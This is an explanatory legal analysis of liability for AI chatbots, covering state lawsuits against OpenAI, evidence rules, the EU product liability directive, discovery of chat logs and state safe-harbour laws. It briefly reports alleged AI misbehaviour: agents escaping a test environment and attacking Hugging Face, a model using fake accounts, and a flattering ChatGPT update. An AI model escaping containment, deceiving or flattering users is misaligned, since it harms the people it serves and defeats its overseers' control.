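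Suppose the pharmacy chain's website promises that "a pharmacist reviews every safety alert". At the chain's original threshold, pharmacists had time to read only 100 of each day's 400 alerts. Starting with the most urgent might have been reasonable, but the promise would still have been false for the other 300. The chain's staffing records could then help it defeat a negligence claim but cause it to lose a deception claim.

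Arkansas wants a penalty of $10,000 for each violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person. If a court counted each of 50,000 misled customers as a violation, the basic penalty would be $500 million. Arkansas also wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work.

Courts usually excuse a vague boast such as "we care about safety" as sales talk. Specific statements carry more risk. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer imminent threats against others to the police. By April 2026 its wording was "we notify law enforcement" when a risk is imminent and credible. The second version is more reassuring, but a single failure to report such a risk could prove it false. OpenAI published that version after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so it can't have misled anyone before the attack.

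California sued separately in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts assurances of "strict control" and constant oversight during OpenAI's experiments with the company's alleged failure to notice that AI agents had escaped a test environment. The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the state says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Florida, which in June became the first state to sue OpenAI, goes further and alleges that the company was "suppressing internal safety warnings", according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

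None of these states has yet proved its case. In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI answers that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Its better defence is that it published many of its own bad results, including falling self-harm scores and the weakness of its safeguards in long conversations. Those admissions help an injured person prove that OpenAI knew of a danger. They also make it harder for a state to prove that OpenAI hid the danger, although the states would reply that few parents read system cards.

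*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general has quoted Altman's recent remark to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark may persuade a jury that OpenAI is reckless, but it is poor evidence of deception because Altman made it openly.

### Can a later fix prove an earlier fault?

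In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. A parent whose child died before then might want to tell the jury that OpenAI could have built it sooner. Whether the jury hears this argument depends on the court and the type of claim.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars evidence of a safety measure taken after an injury when a claimant offers it to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. One reason is that companies might delay repairs if each repair counted as an admission of fault. Another is that a repair proves little about earlier carelessness, since people often learn of a danger from the accident itself.

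California Evidence Code section 1151 has a similar rule for "negligence or culpable conduct", but doesn't mention defective products. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man hurt in a crash blamed the aluminium gearbox housing of the company's Scout vehicle. After the accident, the company switched to malleable iron, which is stronger. California's Supreme Court held that the jury could hear about the change because strict liability doesn't depend on culpable conduct. The court thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep evidence of the change from one jury.

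| Where the case is heard | Later fix as proof of negligence | Later fix as proof of a defective design |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| California state court | Not allowed | Allowed |

The Tumbler Ridge suits are in federal court in San Francisco, and the coordinated ChatGPT cases are in state court there. Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 even when state law governs the rest of the claim, so a jury in one court might hear about an improvement to ChatGPT that a jury in the other does not.

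*Ault*'s reasoning fits chatbots well. A developer with a billion users has too much at stake to leave a known danger in place for the years a lawsuit takes, and competition forces it to release new versions anyway. But a new model may differ from the old one in thousands of ways, whereas an engineer can point to what changed in a new gearbox. A claimant who relies on a later version should therefore have to show which change made it safer.

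Both rules also have limits that matter for software:

- **Other purposes:** A claimant can use a later fix for a purpose other than proving fault. If OpenAI said it had no feasible way to spot banned users who open new accounts, the victims could answer with a tool it built later.
- **Timing:** The rules cover only measures taken after the injury. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after Adam Raine's death but before that of Mathias Habib in April 2026. For Habib's family, the controls are part of the product he used. Because developers update chatbots constantly, a fix that comes after one person's injury often comes before another's.
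- **Investigations:** Many federal courts exclude the repair but admit the investigation that led to it. The rule might keep out OpenAI's decision to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, while letting in its published admission that launching the update was a mistake.

If OpenAI persuades the judge to send the cases to Canada, the victims probably won't be able to use Altman's letter of apology to prove fault. British Columbia's *Apology Act* prevents courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault, while the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence have no general protection for apologies.

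### Does this punish companies for looking?

A company lawyer who has read about *Grimshaw* and Tumbler Ridge might advise a client to test less, flag fewer users and write less down. In the following invented example, that advice would save the client money.

Ten users a year come to serious harm, at a cost of $10 million each. A detector would flag five of them in advance. Victims win 90% of the time if the company had flagged the danger, and 20% if it hadn't:

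| | Incidents that still happen | Total harm | Expected damages the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 10 | $100 million | $20 million |
| Detector, and staff prevent 3 of the 5 flagged incidents | 7 | $70 million | $28 million |
| Detector, and staff prevent 4 of the 5 | 6 | $60 million | $19 million |

In the second row, the detector spares three people from harm but adds $8 million to the company's bill, because victims nearly always win their claims over the two incidents that the detector flagged but staff failed to prevent. The worry is therefore reasonable, but the problem shrinks as staff get better at acting on alerts. In the third row, they prevent four of the five incidents, and the company pays slightly less than it would have without a detector, before counting the cost of the detector.

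Courts can also make ignorance more expensive. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker with asbestosis sued manufacturers that had never tested how their asbestos products affected the people who installed them. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict against them, holding that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and must test it. In the example, if victims won more than 28% rather than 20% of cases against a company with no detector, even the second row would be cheaper than having no detector.

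The absence of a safety test helps a claimant seeking ordinary damages more than one seeking punitive damages. A company is negligent if it should have known of a danger, but a jury can usually award punitive damages only if the company knew of the danger or deliberately avoided finding out. To prove deliberate avoidance, claimants would have to show that somebody proposed a test and that a manager turned it down because of what it might reveal, and few managers put that reason in writing.

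Fear of liability could also make companies report too much. If staying silent about one dangerous user could cost a company $100 million and a false report costs it nothing, its safest policy is to report every account that frightens a reviewer to the police. Officers would visit novelists, teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts, and others would stop confiding in chatbots. Eric Goldman tells Michigan Public that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to those who need them, and that it is often unclear what causes someone to commit an atrocity. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. That could reduce overreporting if the law also specified which threats count, because a company that followed it would no longer have to guess what a jury might think years later.

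### Reviews that courts can't use

Aviation and medicine have tried to encourage people to look for danger by keeping some safety reviews out of lawsuits.

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its view of the probable cause. Federal law bars claimants from using the board's report in a suit for damages, though they can generally use its investigators' factual findings. Pilots and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish them. That rule protects them more from the regulator than from claimants, and at least one court has ordered an airline to hand over reports from a similar programme.

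Hospitals have wider protection. California exempts the records of medical peer review committees from discovery. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that hospitals prepare for approved safety organisations. Neither law covers the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still find out which drug a nurse gave and when.

A similar law for AI could protect a developer's candid discussion of a failure while leaving the facts available. After the methotrexate error, the pharmacy chain's engineers could write that the dose filter was badly designed without having to disclose that sentence to the patient's lawyer. The lawyer would still get the conversation, the filter's settings, the test results and the record of who changed the threshold. An expert could work out from these what the engineers had concluded, but this would cost more.

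The main risk is that companies would label everything a safety review. Hospitals face the same temptation, and courts deal with it partly by separating a patient's treatment from the later discussion of how it went. By that standard, OpenAI's decision in June 2025 about whether to call the police was more like treatment, because staff were dealing with a live danger. The victims could therefore still see what the investigators recommended and who disagreed. The law would protect only what staff wrote after 10 February as they tried to work out what had gone wrong.

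## Who has to prove what, and who gets to see the evidence?

An injured person normally has to prove the case, but the company usually holds most of the evidence. The methotrexate patient has a screenshot and his hospital records. The pharmacy chain and the developer have the logs, the filter settings, the test results and the model itself. If he can't obtain any of these, he may lose a claim he should have won.

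The law can reduce this imbalance by making the company hand over its records. It can also have the court presume a fact, such as that the product was defective, until the company disproves it. American courts rely mainly on the first method. From 9 December 2026, European Union law will use both.

### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. The EU's 27 member states must write its rules into their own laws. It imposes strict liability, so the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

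Article 4 of the directive counts software as a product. The preamble includes AI systems in this, even when the software runs on a company's servers and the customer only connects to it. Under the directive, OpenAI could not use the argument it is making in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service.

But the preamble also excludes "information", such as the contents of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

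The pharmacy chain would argue that the chatbot's "every day" is the same kind of mistake as the newspaper's "hours". The patient could answer that the newspaper printed a fixed text, while the chatbot's software generated its reply as it ran. According to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution", and a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The patient seems to have the better argument, but no court has yet ruled on it.

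The directive covers only some kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless someone used the data for work

A chatbot user who develops a diagnosed psychological illness after months of conversations could claim under the directive without any physical injury, though ordinary distress wouldn't be enough. The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation or money lost by relying on a wrong answer, so it wouldn't have helped Mark Walters or Jake Moffatt. Companies can't claim under it, which rules out the publishers in the Munich case.

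The patient could sue both companies. The chain counts as a manufacturer because it offers the chatbot under its own name, and the developer made a component. If both are liable, he can collect the full amount from either, and the chain's terms of use cannot remove that right. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can pursue its importer or authorised representative.

### Getting a court to order disclosure

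Article 9 lets a claimant ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the directive doesn't define "plausible". The patient's screenshot and hospital records would surely be enough, but somebody who had lost the conversation might struggle to meet this standard.

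The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it has to consider trade secrets and the interests of people outside the case. A request for "all safety documents since 2023" would probably fail, but the court would find it hard to refuse a request for the dose filter's settings on 4 June.

The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can understand. The preamble also covers documents that the company has to create by compiling what it holds. A company with millions of raw log entries might therefore have to produce a readable timeline of one conversation. This is a big change in many European countries. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

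Defendants can use Article 9 too, so the chain could ask for the patient's medical history or his conversations with other chatbots. Such requests can be painful. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the family in *Raine* for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial.

### One wrong dose, with and without the records

Suppose a German pharmacy chain launches a chatbot in April 2027, and in June it tells our patient to take methotrexate every day. He sues, and the court orders the chain to disclose the conversation and the filter's settings and test results.

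In one version of the story, the chain discloses everything. The records show that the dose filter was on and that the chain had tested the chatbot with 30,000 varied questions without finding a wrong dose. The patient starts with no presumption in his favour, but he might gain one in either of two ways.

Under Article 10, a court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. The patient would argue that a pharmacy chatbot malfunctions just as obviously when it recommends a potentially fatal dose. The chain would answer that the malfunction wasn't obvious, because the recommendation was fluently worded and the patient believed it.

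The other route is for claimants who face "excessive difficulties" in proving their case even after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. They need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. According to the preamble, they don't have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. This could matter a lot in Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot was defective, the patient loses under the usual standard but wins under the lower one, provided that German courts read "likely" as "more likely than not".

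But the chain's openness weakens his argument for the lower standard. He has the test results and can replay his conversation hundreds of times, so the chain can argue that he faces no excessive difficulty.

In the other version, the chain produces a two-page safety protocol and refuses to disclose the rest, calling it a trade secret. Under Article 10, the court then presumes that the chatbot was defective, because the chain failed to disclose relevant evidence. The patient doesn't need an expert or a theory about the filter. Most people would infer the same thing, since a chain whose logs showed a working filter would normally want the judge to see them, and the court can protect genuine secrets in other ways.

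Either way, once the court has established a defect, it also presumes that the defect caused the harm if such a defect typically causes that kind of harm. Methotrexate poisoning, for example, is the kind of harm one would expect from a chatbot that tells patients to take the drug daily.

| | Chain discloses its records | Chain withholds them |
|---|---|---|
| Is a defect presumed? | Only if the court finds an obvious malfunction, or excessive difficulties and a likely defect | Yes |
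| Is causation presumed? | Yes, once a defect is established | Yes, unless the chain disproves the defect |
| What could rebut the presumptions? | The full log, test results, evidence of what he actually took | Mostly the evidence it has refused to show |

The chain can rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps best with its own log. Suppose the log shows that the patient had also asked about folic acid, a vitamin that some people on methotrexate take daily, and that "every day" was the answer to that question, which his screenshot had cut off. A chain that had disclosed its log would probably win on this fact, but a chain that had withheld it would have to disclose it before using the fact. Either chain could also dispute causation with other evidence. For example, if the box he brought to hospital was missing only two doses after a fortnight, he had been following his doctor's instructions.

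The 30,000 clean tests would help the chain less here than in a negligence case. They suggest that wrong doses are rare, but a bottling plant that produces one exploding bottle in 10,000 is still liable for that bottle, and the patient would argue that the reply he received was like that bottle. The chain would answer that all its customers use the same software, so the court should judge the software as a whole.

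### When the records no longer exist

A chain that deleted the conversation before it heard of any claim could say that it had disclosed everything it had, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A court would then find it hard to justify presuming a defect for failure to disclose.

The preamble partly closes this gap by treating a product as presumptively defective if the law required it to log information about its operation and it could not. But the EU AI Act will require few pharmacy chatbots to keep such logs, so the patient would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulties. He could fairly argue that the missing log was one of them.

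A company may therefore do better by deleting its records early than by refusing to hand them over, which is a somewhat perverse incentive. Deleting them after a complaint is much riskier. German courts can hold the destruction of evidence against the party that destroyed it. In American federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to it.

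A company that deletes everything also gives up evidence it may need. Under the directive, the company has to prove any exemption it relies on, and injured people generally have up to ten years from the product's launch to sue.

### What the company can prove in its defence

One exemption in Article 11 lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. A chatbot's maker usually can't use this exemption, because while a product is still under the manufacturer's control, it doesn't cover defects that come from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A company keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which for an online chatbot means the whole time people use it. If an update in May made the dose filter miss methotrexate, the chain couldn't defend itself by showing that the filter worked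 in April.

Another exemption covers defects that nobody could have discovered, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers may hope that this protects them from a model's unpredictable errors, but it has two important limits:

- **Whose knowledge counts:** The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the company itself knew. A chain that never tested its chatbot on methotrexate can't rely on its own ignorance.
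- **When it counts:** The preamble extends the test over the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. If researchers publish a way to detect a fault in August and the company leaves it in place, the exemption won't cover an injury in September.

The exemption wouldn't cover the methotrexate error, because anyone could have found it by asking the chatbot often enough. New behaviour such as Mythos 5's use of fake accounts fits the exemption better, but Anthropic would still have to prove that no available test could have revealed the tendency.

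As the maker of a component, the developer has its own exemption. It isn't liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. If the chain had used the system prompt to tell the model to answer every dosing question in five words and never mention the leaflet, the developer could blame the chain. To prove this, the developer would need the exact system prompt in force on 4 June, so both companies have a reason to keep their own copies.

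Two other provisions limit how companies and claimants can use safeguards as evidence. According to the preamble, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by listing everything that might go wrong. A court also can't find a product defective solely because a better version came out later, so the patient couldn't win just by pointing to a filter the chain installed in July.

When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, Article 7 also requires the court to consider any failure to do so. A company that sells dose filters to pharmacies could face a claim on this basis, even though it never supplied a chatbot.

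### Which products and which countries

The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old law covered products launched before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed the mistake in May.

A chatbot that has been online for years is harder to date. The directive treats a product as new after a "substantial modification", which can be an update. Unless other safety rules set their own threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. A developer that replaces its model in January 2027 could argue that the new model is simply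 safer and that the old law still applies. Claimants will reply that a model with new abilities brings new hazards. Both sides will need the original risk assessment to settle the point.

Not every country will be ready in time. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by August, according to Reed Smith, which at that point knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. As of 4 December, Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

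The delay matters to injured people because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts in a country that missed the deadline have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't add a presumption that the law leaves no room for. An injured Austrian might end up suing the state over the delay.

National laws will also differ, even though the directive is meant to make them uniform. Finland won't allow the exemption for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and Sweden are keeping it. Reed Smith finds the Finnish and Swedish drafts use milder wording than "excessive difficulties", which may make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions. Jones Day reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof. The preamble's stated aim was to avoid such a reversal, so the Court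 of Justice may eventually have to resolve the disagreement.

### The law that Europe dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law for claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, in some conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

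The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025. It made the withdrawal official that October after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree on the proposal, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

As a result, the EU offers no comparable help to people whose harm falls outside the product rules. Someone falsely accused of fraud by a chatbot, or rejected by a hiring tool because of her sex, may have to prove fault under national law, with whatever access to evidence that law allows.

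Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. In a debate on 22 October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, said the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Her argument doesn't really answer the complaint, because the AI Act regulates companies' conduct and gives injured people no right to compensation. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

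### California: no blaming the machine

California has taken a much smaller step. Its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. The section bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The section leaves other defences alone. The pharmacy chain could still present evidence that:

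- the reply didn't cause the patient's illness
- the chain couldn't have foreseen the error
- the developer, the patient or somebody else was partly at fault

Without AB 316, a company might have argued that the model's behaviour was an independent event that broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's crime sometimes can. That argument was weak, since companies are generally responsible for the tools they use, so the law mainly spares claimants from having to rebut it. It should also discourage lawyers from inviting jurors to blame the chatbot, which many of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study were ready to do.

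The boundary may still be hard to enforce, because a jury might hear much the same message in "the model acted on its own", which is a forbidden argument, and "no test had ever produced this behaviour", which is evidence about foreseeability. A judge could allow the statement about the tests and stop the company's lawyer from adding that the company therefore shouldn't have to answer for the model.

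AB 316 creates no presumption and gives claimants no new right to see evidence. In California, the patient's lawyer would have to prove the case with what she obtains in discovery.

### Twenty million conversations

Discovery is much broader in the United States than in most European courts. In federal court, a party can demand any material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged. The most detailed dispute so far over an AI company's records is in a copyright case in New York, where The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI for training its models on their work. They wanted ChatGPT's logs partly to find out how often it reproduces their articles.

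The dispute was at first about whether OpenAI could delete output logs. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had chosen to erase. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

The publishers wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million, with names and other identifying details removed. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only those that matched certain terms. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

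OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant. Even if that is right, the sample could contain up to 2,000 relevant ones:

20 million × 0.01% = 2,000

The court also thought that conversations without copied text could matter, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT. On privacy, it relied on three protections: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see the rest.

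Injury cases could use the same method to measure how often a safeguard fails. Suppose a user asks how often to take methotrexate in one conversation in 100,000. A random sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 200 of these. If 6% of them contained a wrong answer, an expert reviewing them would find about 12 errors. This would be direct evidence from real use, so the usual doubts about simulated patients wouldn't apply.

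But most injured people don't need a sample that large. The patient's own conversation raises no privacy problem, because he is the one asking for it. He needs other people's conversations only to prove how common the error was. For that, OpenAI's original proposal to search first would work better than it did for the publishers, because a search for one drug's name would find nearly all the relevant conversations and leave out millions of unrelated ones.

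Removing names also protects people less than it appears to. In 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million searches after replacing its users' names with numbers. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 from her searches as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. People tell chatbots far more than they type into a search box. The New York order is safer than AOL's release because only the lawyers and experts in the case may read the conversations, but that protection depends on all of them keeping the files secure.

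### Internal messages and lawyers' advice

Logs show what the system did. Claimants who want punitive damages also need to know what people inside the company thought, which usually means reading their emails and chat messages.

Companies may withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. This privilege lets a safety team ask its lawyers whether it has to report a user, without fear that the question will end up in court. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A test result showing that 6% of patients get the wrong dose is still subject to discovery even if an engineer sends it only to a lawyer.

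The copyright cases tested these limits. OpenAI had deleted two sets of training data made from a pirate library of books, and the authors suing it wanted to know why. OpenAI first said that it had stopped using the data, but later claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Judge Wang held that it couldn't do both. She also found that many messages in the relevant chat channels weren't privileged because nobody in them was seeking legal advice, and a lawyer's presence in the channel didn't change that. OpenAI asked Judge Stein to overturn her order, so her view of how it lost the privilege is best read as an example of the argument rather than as settled law.

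That argument rests on a much older principle. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a defendant who testifies that he believed his conduct was legal lets the other side ask what his lawyers told him. A company that defends its safeguards runs the same risk. If the pharmacy chain's chief executive testifies that she raised the alert threshold in good faith after a full legal review, the patient's lawyer will ask to see the review. The chain could avoid this by relying only on its test results and staffing figures.

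In Europe, the same messages may have less protection. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries don't recognise privilege for advice from a company's in-house lawyers. An international developer might have to give a German or Spanish court a memo that it could have withheld in California. However, the directive tells courts to protect communications that are privileged under their own national law.

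### Protecting secrets without hiding the evidence

Developers have good reasons to keep some material confidential. A competitor could copy a system prompt, and users who knew a classifier's threshold might learn to stay just below it. But confidentiality is rarely a reason to withhold evidence altogether. Article 9 lets European courts restrict who may read a document or attend a hearing, and American judges routinely allow only lawyers and outside experts to see sensitive documents.

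The Dutch draft law has raised doubts about whether such protections work well enough in practice. Jones Day reports that safeguards for trade secrets under Dutch law don't apply automatically or may be too weak. A claimant can reduce the risk by asking for the least sensitive evidence that would answer the question:

| What the patient's lawyer wants to know | The company's main objection | A limited way to find out |
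|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot told him | None that is convincing | Hand over his whole conversation |
| Whether the filter was on, and who changed it | Users could learn to evade it | Show the settings to lawyers and experts only |
| How often other patients got a wrong dose | Other patients' privacy | Let a neutral expert search the logs and report the totals |
| Whether a different safeguard would have stopped the reply | The model's weights are its most valuable secret | Run the replay on the developer's own servers while experts watch |

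The last arrangement keeps the weights safe, but the claimant has to trust the developer's machines. In the copyright cases, lawyers for The New York Times and other newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers the company controlled. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased some of the search results. The newspapers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, but they had to redo much of the work. An expert running a replay should save every result somewhere else as soon as it appears.

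### What the public gets to see

Even when both sides have the evidence, a court may seal it so that the public can't see it. Federal courts in California generally require "compelling reasons" to seal documents that matter to the merits of a case, because the public has an interest in knowing the reasons for a judge's ruling.

The Tumbler Ridge suits are an early test of how courts handle chatbot logs. Judge Corley ordered the release of the shooter's conversations but withheld advice on making weapons, which makes sense because publishing it would repeat the harm. The rest of the conversations may let outsiders check OpenAI's count of refusals against what ChatGPT wrote.

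The balance could be different for a living user. The methotrexate patient might accept that strangers will read about his tablets, but someone who had told a chatbot about an abortion or an affair might drop a good claim to avoid publicity. Courts can let such people sue under a pseudonym or redact details unrelated to the safeguards.

Most documents exchanged in discovery are never filed in court or used at trial, so they usually stay private. If the pharmacy chain settles with the patient before its chatbot's filter settings are filed or used at trial, the next person the chatbot misleads may have to fight to obtain the same settings.

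## Should documented safety measures earn legal protection?

The pharmacy chain can already show jurors its dose filter, tests and logs, but it can't know in advance how much credit they will give it. Some legislators want to promise companies legal protection if they document certain safety measures. The promises vary greatly in strength:

| Legal effect | What it would mean for the chain | Where it appears |
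|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | Jurors weigh the records along with everything else | Ordinary negligence law |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court assumes the chain was careful until someone proves otherwise | Texas |
| Affirmative defence | The chain wins if it proves that it met the law's conditions | Utah |
| Safe harbour | The chain is immune from certain claims if it meets the conditions | The proposed RISE Act |

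In a negligence claim, the patient already has to prove that the chain was careless, so a presumption of care changes little unless the law also demands stronger proof to overcome it. The European presumptions of a defect matter more because they move the burden of proof to the defendant.

An affirmative defence and a safe harbour can overlap, since a company usually has to show that it qualifies for either. A safe harbour is most valuable when its conditions are easy to check, such as whether a document was on a website, because a judge may then end the case before discovery.

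### Three state laws that leave injury claims alone

Utah and Texas have enacted protections for AI companies. Colorado once planned to, but its new law offers none:

| | Utah | Texas | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 7 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main subject | Mental health chatbots | AI built or used with certain harmful aims | Automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters |
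| What companies document | A written policy, and records of models, training data and safety work | Nothing in advance | Intended uses, known limits, types of training data, version history |
| Who checks | Nobody before a dispute | The attorney general, after a complaint | The attorney general |
| Reward for compliance | Affirmative defence | Defence for violations a company finds itself | None |
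| Protection from private injury suits | None | None | None |

Utah's HB 452, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2025), has the most detailed conditions. A supplier that wants the defence must write a policy, file it with the state and follow it. The policy must describe 15 kinds of procedure, from involving licensed therapists in development to responding in real time when someone is in physical danger. One is testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot "poses no greater risk to a user" than a licensed human therapist would.

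That standard is hard to meet because ruling out a rare harm takes a very large number of varied tests. But to file the policy, the supplier only has to provide some basic details and pay a fee. No official has to approve it, and the supplier can carry out the required safety reviews itself. A judge may be the first outsider to examine the testing, when the supplier has to prove it was following its policy at the time of the alleged violation.

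The defence applies only to accusations of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under Utah's licensing law, such as practising therapy without a licence. If a chatbot contributed to a user's suicide and the user's parents sued, the defence wouldn't help the company. It is still useful in licensing cases because the Utah Legislature's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* generally makes people strictly liable when the state brings one. Without the defence, a supplier couldn't escape liability by showing that it had been careful.

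Texas's law, TRAIGA, presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they documented anything. This presumption seems to have very little effect, because the bans in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* depend mostly on what a company intended, and none mentions reasonable care. For example, one prohibits deploying AI in a way that "intentionally aims to incite" suicide.

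TRAIGA's more useful protection is for companies that discover their own violations. A company can't be liable for a violation it finds through feedback, through testing such as red-teaming, or by following state guidelines. An internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, or another recognised framework.

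Lawyers read this part of the law differently. Greenberg Traurig lists compliance with NIST's framework as a defence by itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition of the defence for companies that find a violation themselves. The law's wording supports the narrower reading, because it mentions compliance with a framework only as a condition for relying on an internal review. A company that followed NIST's framework but first heard of a violation from the attorney general would have no defence on this ground.

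The literal wording of the defence doesn't require a company to fix what it finds, though a court might hesitate to protect a company that didn't. A company also seems unlikely to learn from a red-team test that it had intended to encourage suicide. The defence might matter most in a large company, where one team could do something the others didn't know about.

Only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation the company can't fix. Good test records could protect a company from that penalty, but an injured person could still sue for negligence or product liability.

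Colorado's 2024 law would have offered broader legal protection. It imposed a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and presumed that companies had met the duty if they followed its rules on risk management and documentation. The state replaced that law in May 2026, before those duties took effect. Davis Polk notes that the new law omits the duty of care and the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments. The presumption has gone too, since it only served to show that companies had met that duty.

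The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) states that compliance is "not a defense" to breaking any other law, and it does not affect product liability claims. It may even help claimants, because developers must keep version numbers, change logs and notices of important updates for at least three years, and a claimant's lawyer could request these in discovery. But the law exempts a chatbot that only gives information, provided it isn't intended for decisions about people's access to services and its terms of use prohibit using it for them. The pharmacy chain could probably use this exemption.

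### A shield for catastrophes

Illinois considered much stronger protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have protected developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The incident also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model acting on its own that would be a crime if a person did it.

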